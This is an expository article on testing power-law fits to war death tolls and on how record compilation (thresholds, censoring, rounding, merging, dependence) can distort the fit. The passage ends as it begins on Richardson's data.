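# Power-law fits to war deaths and the effect of how conflict data are compiled

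## What a power law is and how a fit is tested

A power law is a probability distribution in which very large values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. Researchers have fitted power laws to city populations, earthquake intensities and the sizes of power cuts. In the 1940s Lewis Fry Richardson, an English pioneer of numerical weather forecasting, proposed that the number of people killed in a war also follows a power law, and others have been testing the idea on better data since.

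The sizes of wars are uneven enough to make a power law worth testing. The Correlates of War project, an academic database used in much of the statistical work on war, lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports from these data a median of 7,900 battle deaths per war and 16,634,907 in the Second World War.

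The choice of curve matters most for wars larger than any so far, such as one that kills a hundred million soldiers, because their likelihood can only be estimated from a curve fitted to smaller wars. In a power law, one number, the exponent, determines how fast the likelihood falls as size grows. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, fitted a power law and estimated a 43% chance per century of another war at least as deadly as the Second World War. In *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, a Nautilus interview about the same model, he extended the curve to a war with a billion battle deaths. The estimated median wait was 1,339 years, with a 5% chance of a wait under 400 years. Clauset said these figures should not be taken as predictions. He uses them to examine the assumption that the rules of war stay constant.

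A standard statistical test can reject a power law, and a rejection undercuts estimates of this kind. But analysts run the test on a record compiled by people, who set a minimum number of deaths for entry, missed some clashes, rounded some tolls, recorded several fights as one and published while wars were still going on. To find out whether such choices and accidents sometimes make the test reject a true power law, we need to define exactly the law, the test and the ways in which a record can go wrong.

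### The exponent and what it controls

In a power law the density of events of size x is proportional to x to the power minus alpha. The rule can hold only above some lower cutoff, x_min, because the density would otherwise grow without limit as x approaches zero. Real data also rarely follow the law at small sizes. With the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, the density is

p(x) = ((alpha − 1) / x_min) × (x / x_min)^(−alpha)

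and the chance that an event above the cutoff reaches at least size x is

P(x) = (x / x_min)^(−(alpha − 1)).

Alpha is the density exponent. The smaller it is, the more weight very large events have. The exponent in the formula for P(x), alpha minus 1, is the tail index. Many authors report the tail index instead, and some also call it alpha. For example, *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) describes a power law as extremely heavy-tailed when "alpha" is 1 or less, which corresponds to a density exponent of 2 or less. Comparing exponents across papers without checking the convention can therefore produce an error of 1, which is large for these exponents.

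The chance of an event reaching ten times a given size is smaller by a factor of 10^(alpha − 1), which is about 32 if alpha is 2.5. Clauset's estimate of alpha for wars is 1.53, with a standard error of 0.07, which gives a factor of only 3.4. Even this small error greatly changes the estimated chance of very large wars. His fit starts at 7,061 battle deaths, and by the formula above, a war that passes that mark has a 0.19% chance of reaching a billion. The chance is 0.43% if alpha is one standard error lower and 0.08% if it is one standard error higher.

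*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* (Newman, 2005) shows that the mean of a power law is infinite when alpha is 2 or less, and that the variance is infinite when alpha is 3 or less. Any actual list of wars has a finite average, but if the underlying mean is infinite, the average of one list is a poor guide to the average of the next, because a single new event can exceed all the earlier ones combined. Clauset illustrates a power law with human height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today, about 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would stand 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

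The largest event also keeps growing as the record gets longer, roughly in proportion to n^(1/(alpha − 1)), where n is the number of events. If the number of events increases tenfold, the largest event becomes about 4.6 times bigger when alpha is 2.5 and about 77 times bigger when alpha is 1.53. A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence of how large later events could be.

If an analyst raises the cutoff and drops all events below it, the remaining events still follow a power law with the same alpha.

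### Estimating alpha

A power law appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and for about a century the usual way to fit one was to draw a line through a histogram and measure its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman showed in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007; published in *SIAM Review* in 2009) that this method can be badly wrong. They drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with an alpha of 2.5 and fitted lines to histograms of them. The fits gave an alpha of 1.39 or 1.19, depending on the width of the bars, and the error estimates did not reveal the problem.

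They recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the alpha under which the observed data are most probable. For a known cutoff the answer is a short formula:

alpha = 1 + n / (sum of ln(x_i / x_min))

Here n is the number of events at or above the cutoff, x_i is the size of the i-th event, and ln is the natural logarithm. The standard error is approximately (alpha − 1)/√n. This method gave 2.50 on the same simulated numbers.

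Suppose five clashes killed 10, 12, 15, 25 and 80 people, and the cutoff is 10. Dividing each toll by 10 and taking natural logarithms gives 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.92 and 2.08, which add up to 3.58. Five divided by 3.58 is 1.40, and adding 1 gives an alpha of about 2.40. The standard error is 1.40 divided by √5, or about 0.62. The range within one standard error of the estimate runs from 1.78, where the mean is infinite, to 3.02, where both the mean and the variance are finite, so five events are too few to determine whether either is finite.

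The true uncertainty is larger still. The estimator overestimates alpha on average in small samples, and the paper's appendix gives the exact formulas for a known cutoff. If the true alpha is 2.40, estimates from samples of five events average 2.75, with a standard deviation of about 1.0. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Clauset, Shalizi and Newman suggest a working minimum of 50 events for a reliable estimate.

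The formula assumes that sizes can take any value, but deaths come in whole numbers. Replacing x_min with x_min minus one half corrects most of the resulting error and changes the estimated exponent for the five clashes from 2.40 to 2.30. The corrected formula is accurate to about 1% at cutoffs of about 6 or more. The uncorrected formula needs a cutoff of around 100 to be that accurate, and at a cutoff of 1 it gave an exponent of 4.46 when the true value was 2.5. The correction therefore matters much more for skirmishes with two or three dead than for wars with thousands.

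The standard error is also calculated for a fixed cutoff, and changing the cutoff can move alpha by much more than that error. Newman fitted the frequencies of all the words in *Moby Dick* and got 2.20 ± 0.01. The later paper fitted only words that occur at least seven times and got 1.95 ± 0.02. A power law with the first exponent has a finite mean, while one with the second has an infinite mean. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) puts the realistic uncertainty of Newman's exponents at 15% or more, compared with a statistical error of about 1%, and attributes part of the disagreement between the two studies to their choice of fitting range.

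### The 2009 recipe

An analyst can fit a power law to any data, including data that look nothing like one. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman therefore made the estimate part of a three-step procedure, which is what most researchers now mean when they write that they tested for a power law.

In step one, the analyst chooses the cutoff and alpha together. For each candidate cutoff, the analyst estimates alpha from the events at or above it and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the data and the fitted model. The analyst then keeps the cutoff with the smallest KS distance, along with its alpha. For the five clashes, the KS distance is 0.20. This gap occurs at 10 deaths, where the data's cumulative curve has reached 0.20 and the fitted curve is still at zero.

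Too low a cutoff includes small events that do not follow the law and biases alpha, while too high a cutoff discards good data. In simulations with a true cutoff of 100, the error in alpha grew quickly as the chosen cutoff fell below 100 and slowly as it rose above 100. The method found the cutoff well when about 1,000 or more events lay above it, far more than any list of wars can supply. With fewer events, the choice is unreliable. For a set of 4,581 email address books, the method kept 196 in the tail, with an uncertainty of 449. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (Altmann, 2024) notes that choosing a cutoff both sets a parameter and truncates the data, which changes how many events the conclusion is based on.

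The second step tests whether the KS distance is larger than chance would produce. A computer generates thousands of synthetic datasets, each with as many events as the real one. For each event, it draws from the fitted power law with a probability equal to the share of real events above the cutoff, and otherwise picks a random real event from below the cutoff. It then estimates a new cutoff and alpha for each synthetic dataset and computes the KS distance from that fit. The p-value is the share of synthetic datasets with a larger KS distance than the real data.

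Each synthetic dataset needs its own fitted curve. A curve tends to lie closer to the data it was fitted to than to other data, so measuring the synthetic datasets against the original curve would inflate their distances and raise the p-value, and some bad fits would pass the test. The p-value becomes more precise with more synthetic datasets, and about 2,500 make it accurate to within 0.01.

The recipe rejects the power law if p is 0.1 or less, a threshold set by convention. Many authors in other fields use 0.05, which rejects less often, and *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model* (2024) notes that the network scientist Albert-László Barabási accepts a power law whenever p exceeds 0.01. When the events truly follow a power law and the record is perfect, p is about equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so a threshold of 0.1 rejects roughly one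 true power law in ten. Only rejections beyond that tenth can be blamed on careless compilation.

Step three compares the power law with its rivals. The main rival is the lognormal, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. Another is the exponential, whose tail falls off much faster. The analyst computes how probable the data are under each fitted curve and takes the logarithm of the ratio. A positive result favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival. A result near zero could have either sign by chance, so the analyst also computes a second p-value. A small value here means the sign is unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a small value in step two counts against the power law.

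To check the test's reliability, the three authors drew 1,000 samples from a power law and 1,000 from a lognormal at every sample size. Choosing between the two distributions by the sign of the log-likelihood ratio alone misclassified a substantial share of the samples. When they counted only results with p below 0.05 and classed the rest as undecided, the errors fell to a few per thousand. A power law with an exponential cutoff, which bends downward at the far end, needs an adjusted test because it contains the pure power law as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

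*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026), a study of insurance losses from cyber attacks, still uses the same estimation method, the same refitting of synthetic data, and the same comparison with a lognormal and a power law with cutoff.

### High p-values and small samples

A p-value above 0.1 means that the test did not reject the power law, so the data are compatible with one. Researchers fairly often mistake this for confirmation. For example, *Explaining conflict violence in terms of conflict actor dynamics* (2023), a study of the Colombian conflict from 1989 to 2018, found an alpha of 2.54 and a p-value above 0.1, and concluded that the result confirms a power law.

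Data that pass the test may be just as compatible with another distribution. When Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied their test to 24 datasets, from bird sightings to blackouts, 17 passed. But they could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, and both curves remained plausible for wars and terrorist attacks. The two curves nearly coincide over the range that real data cover, but they diverge at larger sizes that nobody has observed, and a forecast of a giant war depends on those sizes.

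Small samples can pass the test even when they don't come from a power law. The 2009 paper tested this on data from a power law with an alpha of 2.5, a lognormal and an exponential, all starting at 15. With 100 observations or fewer, the average p-value for all three was above 0.1, so the test could not distinguish the power law from the lognormal, or even from the exponential, whose tail is very different. The p-values for the lognormal and exponential fell toward zero only with more data. A high cutoff worsens the problem because only the events above it count, and a dataset with thousands of entries may have a few dozen in its tail.

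Part of the weakness comes from the KS distance itself. *Nonparametric goodness of fit tests for Pareto type-I distribution* (2024) measures how often various tests reject the Pareto distribution, another name for the power law above a cutoff, when the data come from a different distribution. In samples of 25, the KS test rejected it 58% of the time for data from one such distribution and only 10% of the time for data from another. The Anderson-Darling test, which gives the tails more weight, rejected it 92.5% and 59% of the time. However, the Anderson-Darling test worked poorly for choosing the cutoff. When Clauset, Shalizi and Newman used it for that, it set the cutoff ten or more times too high.

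Very large samples, by contrast, can fail the test too easily. No real quantity follows a formula exactly, and large databases tend to make the deviations statistically significant, so a rejection from a huge dataset may reflect a departure too small to matter. Altmann argues that large databases invariably have this effect, but a power law passed the test on a day of AT&T telephone calls with more than 100,000 customers in the tail (p = 0.63), although a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better. Altmann also stresses that the likelihood formulas treat observations as independent, and clashes in the same campaign may well not be.

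### How a record departs from the events

Six kinds of departure matter for war and terrorism, and the five clashes can show what most of them do to alpha.

An inclusion threshold excludes events or conflicts with too few deaths from a dataset. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* explains that the Correlates of War project counts fighting between states as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. A threshold on the size of the events themselves does little harm to the fit if the analyst's cutoff is above it, because the tail keeps its exponent. A threshold on something else, such as a year's total, can do more harm. In yearly data that excluded totals below 25 deaths, Clauset, Walter and colleagues found that small conflicts seemed to escalate from one year to the next. They attribute this to the threshold, since conflicts that shrink below it disappear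 from the data.

Upper truncation means that events have a largest possible size. A war cannot kill more people than are alive, but an ordinary power law gives some probability to larger death tolls. Newman warns in a footnote that the estimator needs changing when such a limit exists. Otherwise the estimate of alpha is too high, because the very large values that would have lowered it cannot occur.

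An event is censored when we know only that it is at least a certain size, as with a war that is still going on. Suppose the clash with 80 deaths has not finished and will end with 400. The interim count gives an alpha of 2.40, and the final count would give 1.96. Dropping the clash gives 3.66, which is even further from the final value. Researchers do drop such cases, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues did when they left conflicts still under way in 2008 out of their comparison of war sizes.

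Conflict records are usually less complete for smaller events, because a bomb that kills 80 people makes the news and an ambush that kills one may go unreported. If the clash with 12 deaths were missing from the record, alpha would fall from 2.40 to 2.18.

Heaping is the piling up of records on round or placeholder numbers such as 10, 100 or 1,000. Abdou and Johnson (2026), in *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, give the example of 18 deaths reported as 20. They argue that rounding quickly worsens the goodness of fit but has less effect on alpha, so they report exponents without judging the fit. The same happens with the five clashes, where recording the 12 as 10 moves alpha only from 2.40 to 2.47 but doubles the KS distance from 0.20 to 0.40. Even if rounding is a reason to distrust a failed test, it is not evidence that the events follow a power law.

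Merged events are several incidents recorded as one. If the clashes with 12 and 15 deaths are recorded as a single event with 27, alpha drops to 2.00. Compilers sometimes do the reverse and spread one total over many entries. In the yearly data that Clauset, Walter and colleagues use, many tolls are a conflict's total divided by its length in years. They suspect that this explains why 44% of year-to-year comparisons in civil wars show no change.

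### False rejection, undetected bias and weak tests

These departures can mislead an analyst in three ways that call for different remedies, and discussions of conflict data often run them together.

A false rejection is a finding that the data do not follow a power law when the events themselves do. Heaping is a likely cause, since it opens gaps between the data and the fitted curve while hardly changing alpha. An analyst who believes the rejection may switch to a lognormal, which has a thinner tail, and underestimate the largest wars. A simulation can reveal the problem by generating events from a known power law, distorting the record in a known way, and checking whether the test rejects more than the one in ten samples it would reject without the distortion.

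A fit can pass the test and still give the wrong exponent when small events are missing from the data. Suppose the chance that a clash is recorded grows with the square root of its death toll, so that a clash with 40 deaths is twice as likely to be recorded as one with 10. Multiplying the power law by that chance gives the recorded clashes a density proportional to x to the power minus (alpha − 0.5), which is also an exact power law. A true alpha of 2.5 would then appear as 2.0, the threshold for an infinite mean, and the p-value would not reveal the error. The pattern must stop at some size because no chance can exceed one, but it may hold across most of the sizes that occur in a conflict. Within that range, a larger sample of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. Correcting it requires finding out which clashes the compilers missed.

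A test is weak when it has too few events to reject most wrong models. The p-value is then high and alpha may even be right, but the result would have looked much the same if the events had followed a lognormal. Compilers shrink the sample whenever they apply a threshold that removes events or merge several events into one. A badly distorted record can therefore pass the test because its compilers left out so much, while the same distortion could lead to rejection in a database ten times the size.

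## Simulated power laws that the test wrongly rejects

Nobody knows what distribution the sizes of wars follow. When the test rejects a power law for a list of wars, the sizes may not follow one or the list may be flawed, and the p-value can't distinguish between the two. In simulations, researchers can draw the data from a power law, so any rejections beyond the 5% or 10% that the threshold allows must have some other cause. Three teams have constructed such cases in which the test rejects most, or nearly all, of the samples.

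### A cutoff below the true tail

The earliest case comes from nuclear physics. Corral, Font and Camacho (2011), in *Non-characteristic Half-lives in Radioactive Decay*, fitted power laws to the half-lives of 3,002 unstable nuclides (types of atomic nucleus that decay), which range from tiny fractions of a second to more than 10^31 seconds. The standard recipe chose a cutoff of about 30 seconds, which left 1,624 nuclides, and the fit gave an alpha of 1.16 and a KS distance of 0.036. None of 1,000 synthetic datasets had a distance that large, so p was 0 and the recipe rejected the power law.

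Corral and colleagues then considered only cutoffs of at least 1,000 seconds. The best was 8.8 × 10^7 seconds, almost three years, which left only 128 nuclides and gave an alpha of 1.09. The KS distance rose to 0.052, but p was now 0.33.

A larger distance can go with a better fit because chance produces larger distances in smaller samples, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Multiplying each distance by √n makes the two fits comparable. The 30-second fit then scores 1.45 and the three-year fit 0.59. For a true power law with a fixed cutoff, the score exceeds about 1.09 in one sample in twenty. The recipe picks a cutoff by comparing raw distances, so it selected the worse fit.

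To check that the method was at fault and not the nuclide data, the team simulated datasets. They drew half-lives above 8.8 × 10^7 seconds from a true power law with an alpha of 1.09 and resampled the real half-lives at random below that threshold. The method gave a p-value of 0 for 80% of these datasets, wrongly rejecting the power law.

Corral and Deluca (2013), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, explain that lowering the cutoff into a region where the power law no longer holds has two opposing effects. It adds events, which shrinks the KS distance, and adds misfit, which increases it. The recipe finds the right cutoff only if the misfit has the larger effect, which isn't guaranteed. For half-lives, the misfit has the smaller effect because values between about 100 and 10^10 seconds nearly follow another power law, with an alpha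 of 1.19. The recipe can therefore extend the tail far into this range without increasing the distance much. The tail then has 1,624 events, enough for the goodness-of-fit test to detect the small mismatch.

The rejection is correct in one sense, because a single power law above 30 seconds is the wrong model. But an analyst would be wrong to conclude from it that the half-lives have no power-law tail at all.

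The case is also extreme, because the tail held only 4% of the data, alpha was barely above 1, and the rest of the distribution happened to resemble the tail. In the simulations by Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, which had a simpler shape below the cutoff, the recipe located the cutoff well once about 1,000 events lay above it. A conflict record is at risk if it contains many small clashes whose sizes fall off at a slightly different rate from those of the large ones. An inclusion threshold helps if it lies above the point where the true tail begins, because every cutoff the recipe can try is then inside the tail and none is too low.

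Corral and Deluca propose a different way to choose the cutoff. The analyst computes a p-value for each candidate cutoff, using only the events above it, and keeps the lowest cutoff whose p-value exceeds a set level. This gives the widest range over which the power law is acceptable. They recommend a level such as 0.20 as safer than the customary 0.05. For the nuclides, the method gives a cutoff of 3.2 × 10^7 seconds (about a year), with 143 nuclides and an alpha of 1.089. The result is the same at levels of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50.

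*A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) adapts the procedure to whole-number data, such as death counts. The paper applies it to the word counts of a Finnish novel, Aleksis Kivi's *Seitsemän veljestä*. A power law with an alpha of 2.13 passed the test for all 22,035 different words, including those that occur only once.

The new rule tries cutoffs until one passes, and a high enough cutoff leaves so few events that almost any curve passes. Corral and Deluca found this with 36,748 forest fires in Italy. The lowest passing cutoff was 794 hectares, which left 51 fires and gave an alpha of 2.88, and they dismissed the fit as spurious. They also acknowledge that the p-value used to pick the cutoff is not a p-value for the whole procedure. If the power law also has an upper limit, several separate ranges may pass, and the analyst has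 to choose among them. The rule protects well against false rejection, but a reader needs to know how many events were left in the fit to judge how much a pass means.

### Events that depend on one another

The test checks two assumptions together, that event sizes follow the power law and that they are independent of one another. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, point out that a rejection shows only that at least one of these assumptions is false. Researchers, however, usually take a rejection to mean that the power law is false.

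Gerlach and Altmann simulated numbers from 1 to 1,000 that follow a power law with an alpha of 1.5, but made each number depend on the one before it. The program proposes a fresh draw from the power law one time in a hundred on average. Otherwise it proposes a number at most five away from the last one. It then applies the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule, sometimes rejecting the proposal and repeating the last number, so that the long-run frequencies match the power law exactly. The sequence stays near one size for a while and then jumps, a little like a war in which clashes stay about as deadly as the previous ones until a new offensive begins.

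At the 0.05 level, the standard procedure rejected the power law in almost every sequence of 100,000 numbers. Even in short sequences, it rejected the power law far more than 5% of the time.

More data do not fix this problem. A run of similar values carries little more information than one of them, so a dependent sample strays from the true curve as far as a much smaller independent sample would. Its KS distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sequence grows, but the distances of the independent synthetic datasets start lower and shrink at the same rate, so the dependent sample's distance stays larger by about the same factor. Dependence also biases the estimate of alpha and increases its variability beyond its calculated standard error.

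The size of the problem depends on how long the memory lasts. Gerlach and Altmann measure how far apart two numbers must be before their correlation is no stronger than in a shuffled copy of the sequence. In the constructed data that distance is 407 steps, which gives an effective sample size of 100,000/407, or about 245. Chance deviations grow with the square root of the distance, so they can be about 20 times as large as the recipe allows.

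Their method uses this to correct the test. The analyst shuffles the sequence, picks n events at random, runs the ordinary test on them, and repeats this many times for many values of n. The analyst then relies on the result at the effective sample size. The correction comes from testing fewer events, because 245 events picked at random from 100,000 lie about 400 steps apart on average, far enough to be nearly independent. Shuffling alone would change nothing, since the KS distance does not depend on the order of the events. For the constructed data, the rejection rate fell to 5% at every n below 245. The method also gave the right rate for data with alternating high and low values and for bell-curve data with very long memory.

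An analyst who does not know how long the memory lasts can still report the memory length at which the test's result changes. Gerlach and Altmann did so for 59,555 Californian earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more, which should obey the Gutenberg-Richter law, a power law for earthquake sizes. Rejections rose sharply when the sample reached about 1,000 events. An analyst who believes that earthquakes become independent after about 100 further earthquakes, or some 20 days, must therefore reject the law. Gerlach and Altmann estimated that it takes 791 earthquakes, and with that estimate they could not reject the law, although the test on the full catalogue rejected it.

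Dividing 59,555 by 791 leaves about 75 events, too few for the test to tell a power law even from an exponential. Undersampling to 75 events would also hide rounding, noise and most other defects, so passing at that size doesn't prove that dependence caused the original rejection. Gerlach and Altmann have separate evidence that dependence matters. Without fitting any law, they compared stretches of consecutive earthquakes with the distribution of the whole catalogue. The test rejected the consecutive stretches far more than 5% of the time, but it rejected random selections of the same size at the expected 5% rate. The clustering of earthquakes is therefore enough by itself to make the test reject.

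The corrected test still rejected a power law for the number of connections in a map of the internet, and it was inconclusive for word frequencies in *Ulysses*.

The method needs a long record in time order. A database of dated clashes qualifies, but a list of 95 wars is too short, since any undersampling would leave too few wars to test. The dependence between events also varies with how compilers define an event. If they record every skirmish of an offensive separately, they add events that resemble one another. Recording the offensive as a single battle removes some of this dependence, but also much of the sample.

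### Small errors and logarithmic binning

Errors in event sizes can also produce rejections. Lin and Newberry (2023), in *Seeing through noise in power laws*, drew 1,000 samples of 500 events each from a power law starting at 1, with a tail index of 1.5 (an alpha of 2.5). They either added a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each event or multiplied the event by a random factor that typically changed it by about 20%. They then dropped the events that the error had pushed below 1. The effect of the errors was barely visible on a logarithmic graph.

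With the cutoff held at 1 and a threshold of 0.05, the test rejected 98% of the samples with additive errors and 99% of those with proportional errors. The errors also lowered the estimated tail index by 10% to 13%, to an alpha of roughly 2.3, because the samples had lost some of their smallest events. The 95% confidence interval missed the true value 68% of the time. A forecast from the biased fit would overestimate the frequency of events larger than any in the sample by a factor of about two.

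These rejection rates are a worst case for conflict data. All the true sizes in the simulation are at least 1, so errors can push events below the lower edge and out of the sample but can't bring new ones in. Real wars also occur below the compilers' threshold. If the power law continued well below it, errors would move events across the threshold in both directions, and proportional errors would leave the recorded sizes on a power law with the same alpha. Even in the simulation, errors distort the distribution mainly near the lower edge. When Lin and Newberry used the standard recipe to choose the cutoff, it rose to about 1.4 or 1.5, and the estimates of alpha became almost exactly right, although nearly twice as variable.

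Raising the cutoff cannot help with rounding, because round numbers occur at every size. To handle rounding, Lin and Newberry recommend logarithmic binning. The analyst chooses a ratio, lambda, and sorts the events into bins whose edges are the cutoff times successive powers of lambda. With a cutoff of 10 and a lambda of 2, the bins run from 10 to 20, 20 to 40, 40 to 80 and so on. The analyst then assigns every event the value of its bin's lower edge.

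Binned power-law data follow a simple rule. Each bin holds a fixed fraction of the number in the bin below, lambda^(−(alpha − 1)), and so the exponent survives. The estimate becomes

alpha = 1 + log(1 + 1/k) / log(lambda)

where k is the average bin number, counting the lowest bin as 0. The five clashes with 10, 12, 15, 25 and 80 deaths fall into bins 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. The average is 0.8, which gives an alpha of 2.17, compared with 2.40 from the exact tolls. Recording the 12 as 10, which doubled the KS distance in the unbinned data, now has no effect whatever, because both numbers lie in the same bin.

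Errors still matter if they move an event across a bin edge. The toll of 80 is exactly on an edge and may be 78 rounded up. Corral and Deluca warn against placing histogram bin edges at round values, and their advice applies here too.

Binning lowered the rejection rates. With a lambda of 2, the test rejected 23% of the samples with additive errors and 34% of those with proportional errors. With a lambda of 4, the rates were 5.4% and 6.1%, close to the 5% expected from the threshold. The estimate of alpha also improved, though it became slightly less precise. By Lin and Newberry's formula, the standard error for 500 events rises from 0.067 without binning to 0.080 with a lambda of 4.

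Binning does much more harm to the test's power, its ability to reject a wrong model. With an alpha of 2.5 and a lambda of 4, seven-eighths of the events land in the lowest bin, and 500 events fill only three or four bins. Lin and Newberry measured the loss of power on lognormal tails shaped to resemble the power law. As long as lambda stayed below 2, which gave at least four bins, binning did not reduce power. The test rejected about 90% of the most strongly curved lognormals, but at most 28% of some flatter ones. Power fell when lambda was above 2, and above 4 the test accepted everything. An earlier version of the paper, *Tunable Robustness in Power-Law Inference*, reports that the test rejected 78% of the strongly curved lognormals with a lambda of 2 and 37% with a lambda of 3.

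This makes the restored error rate less reassuring. At 500 events, the bin width that brings false rejections down to 5% is about the width at which the test loses all its power, and a test with no power would also reject about one sample in twenty. A bin width between 2 and 3 is a better compromise, though some false rejections remain.

Larger samples ease the trade-off because they cover a wider range of sizes and allow wider bins. Lin and Newberry suggest a rule based on the ratio r of the largest event to the cutoff. The test loses no power against a lognormal when lambda is at most r^(1/4), and it has none when lambda exceeds r^0.4. The largest war in Clauset's data is about 2,360 times his cutoff of 7,061 deaths, so the rule would permit a lambda of up to about 7. But the rule comes from simulations with 500 events, and the list of wars is far shorter.

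### Three verdicts that binning reverses

Lin and Newberry binned three of the datasets that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman had collected. They kept the cutoff fixed and changed only the bins.

| Data | Events above the cutoff | p without bins | p with narrow bins | p with wide bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes, magnitude 3.5 or more | 5,910 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 (lambda 1.26) | 0.73 (lambda 10) |
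| Fortunes of a billion dollars or more, 2003 | 261 | 0.03 | 0.83 (lambda 2) | 0.69 (lambda 4) |
| US wildfires of 6,324 acres or more | 520 | 0.26 | 0.09 (lambda 2) | 0.01 (lambda 4) |

The earthquake catalogue lists magnitudes to one decimal place. Since magnitude is a logarithm, this is a form of logarithmic binning, with a lambda of about 1.26. Ignoring the binning gives an alpha of 1.84, and allowing for it gives 1.77. The lower alpha nearly doubles the predicted rate of earthquakes above magnitude 7.8, the largest in the catalogue. The power law still failed the test after this correction. Magnitudes such as 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 have too many earthquakes, apparently because the catalogue mixes precise measurements with others rounded to the nearest half or whole magnitude. Bins one full magnitude wide absorb the excess, and the power law then passes.

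This is a second explanation for the failure of the Gutenberg-Richter law, in addition to Gerlach and Altmann's clustering. The two teams used different catalogues, and both causes may be present in each. In the 2024 monograph, Altmann attributes the long disputes over statistical laws mainly to conflicting methods and interpretations, and less to new findings. The dispute over earthquakes is a good example.

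In the Forbes list of the world's richest people, many fortunes are exactly 4 or 5 billion dollars, and others cluster just below a round number, at 8.9 or 9.8 billion. Either bin width removes these clusters. The estimate of alpha changes little, from 2.36 without bins to 2.32 with the wider ones, as expected if heaping worsens the fit without changing the slope.

Binning has the opposite effect on the wildfire data. The full set has 203,784 fires, whose sizes curve visibly on a logarithmic graph, and the standard recipe had found a power law only in the largest 0.3%. When these 520 fires are binned, the test rejects a power law that it passed without binning. The unbinned test gives weight to every small irregularity in the data. Binning removes these irregularities, so the curvature across the whole range stands out. Binning therefore does not always make the test more lenient.

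An analyst who expects a power law can still misuse the method by trying one lambda after another until the test does not reject it. Lin and Newberry recommend reporting several values and distrusting any result that appears at only one. By this standard, the conclusion about wealth is firmer than the one about earthquakes, which passed at only one of the three values they report. The earthquake conclusion relies on independent evidence of heaping at half magnitudes. That evidence is strong, because the probability of such an excess arising by chance is below 0.0001.

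### How much heaping guarantees a rejection

For heaping, unlike the other problems in this section, simple arithmetic shows when the test must reject. Suppose the share of records at one number is m higher than the power law predicts. At that number, the cumulative curve of the data jumps by m more than the fitted curve. The gap between the curves therefore changes by m across the jump, so it must be at least m/2 on one side or the other. The KS distance is then at least m/2, whatever the value of alpha.

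The test rejects a power law when the KS distance exceeds a critical value that shrinks as the sample grows. Above a fixed cutoff, the logarithms of power-law sizes follow an exponential distribution, and for an exponential fitted to the data the 5% critical value is about 1.09/√n in large samples. A simulation by Corral and Deluca agrees with this constant. For 1,000 events and a KS distance of 0.033, or 1.04/√n, it gave p = 0.060, just above the 5% threshold. The textbook formula, which ignores that alpha was fitted to the data, gives p = 0.22 for the same distance.

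Heaping therefore guarantees a rejection at the 0.05 level when

m/2 > 1.09/√n, or n > 4.75/m².

With an excess of 5% on one number, the test rejects the power law once there are about 1,900 events, and with an excess of 10%, about 475. At the recipe's threshold of 0.1, the constant is about 0.99, and these sample sizes fall to roughly 1,570 and 390. They are upper limits because chance deviations add to the gap, so smaller samples with the same heaping will often fail too.

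If the heap lies exactly on the cutoff, a quarter as many events are enough for the test to reject the law, because the fitted curve starts from zero there and cannot pass through the middle of the jump, so the distance is at least m. This is why recording the 12 as 10 worsened the fit to the five clashes so much. The earthquake catalogue would have the same problem even without its half-magnitude heaps, because it rounds magnitudes to one decimal. With an alpha of 1.77, about 16% of the earthquakes at or above the cutoff should appear at magnitude 3.5 itself. The distance is then at least about 0.16, and the critical value for 5,910 events is only 0.014, so a test that treats the magnitudes as continuous was certain to reject the law.

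When the data are whole numbers starting at 1, the test rejects at smaller sample sizes. Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, simulated 10,000 such power laws at each of a range of sample sizes, with alpha between 1.5 and 4, and tabulated the critical values. Their critical value at the 5% significance level is about 0.69/√n, so an excess of 5% guarantees rejection at roughly 760 events and an excess of 10% at roughly 190. Because they pooled many values of alpha, the threshold for any one alpha may be somewhat higher or lower.

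The standard recipe can avoid rejection only by raising the cutoff past the heap. Rejection at the 0.05 level is certain once the heap contains more than 2.18 × √n surplus records, which is 69 for a sample of 1,000. Raising the cutoff only part of the way makes rejection more likely, because n falls while the surplus stays the same. Raising it past one heap soon brings it to the next, because people who round to 10 also round to 20, 50 and 100.

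The amount of heaping a database can have and still pass the test is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events, so quadrupling the database halves that amount. With 47,500 events, a 1% excess on a single number is enough to fail, while a list of 95 wars could have a tenth of its death tolls on one round figure and still pass.

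## Wars between states with at least 1,000 battle deaths

### Richardson's two exponents

In about 1940 Lewis Fry Richardson began to list every deadly quarrel since about 1820, from single murders to the world wars, and he continued until he died in 1953. He counted only deaths that another person had caused deliberately, so he left out deaths from famine and disease. Hayes (2002) explains in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, an essay for American Scientist, that Richardson took the wars from histories, beginning with the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the murders from national crime reports. Riots, raids and insurrections were too small for historians to notice and too political for criminologists. Richardson filled this gap by interpolation and other estimates, and he admitted that these results were weak.

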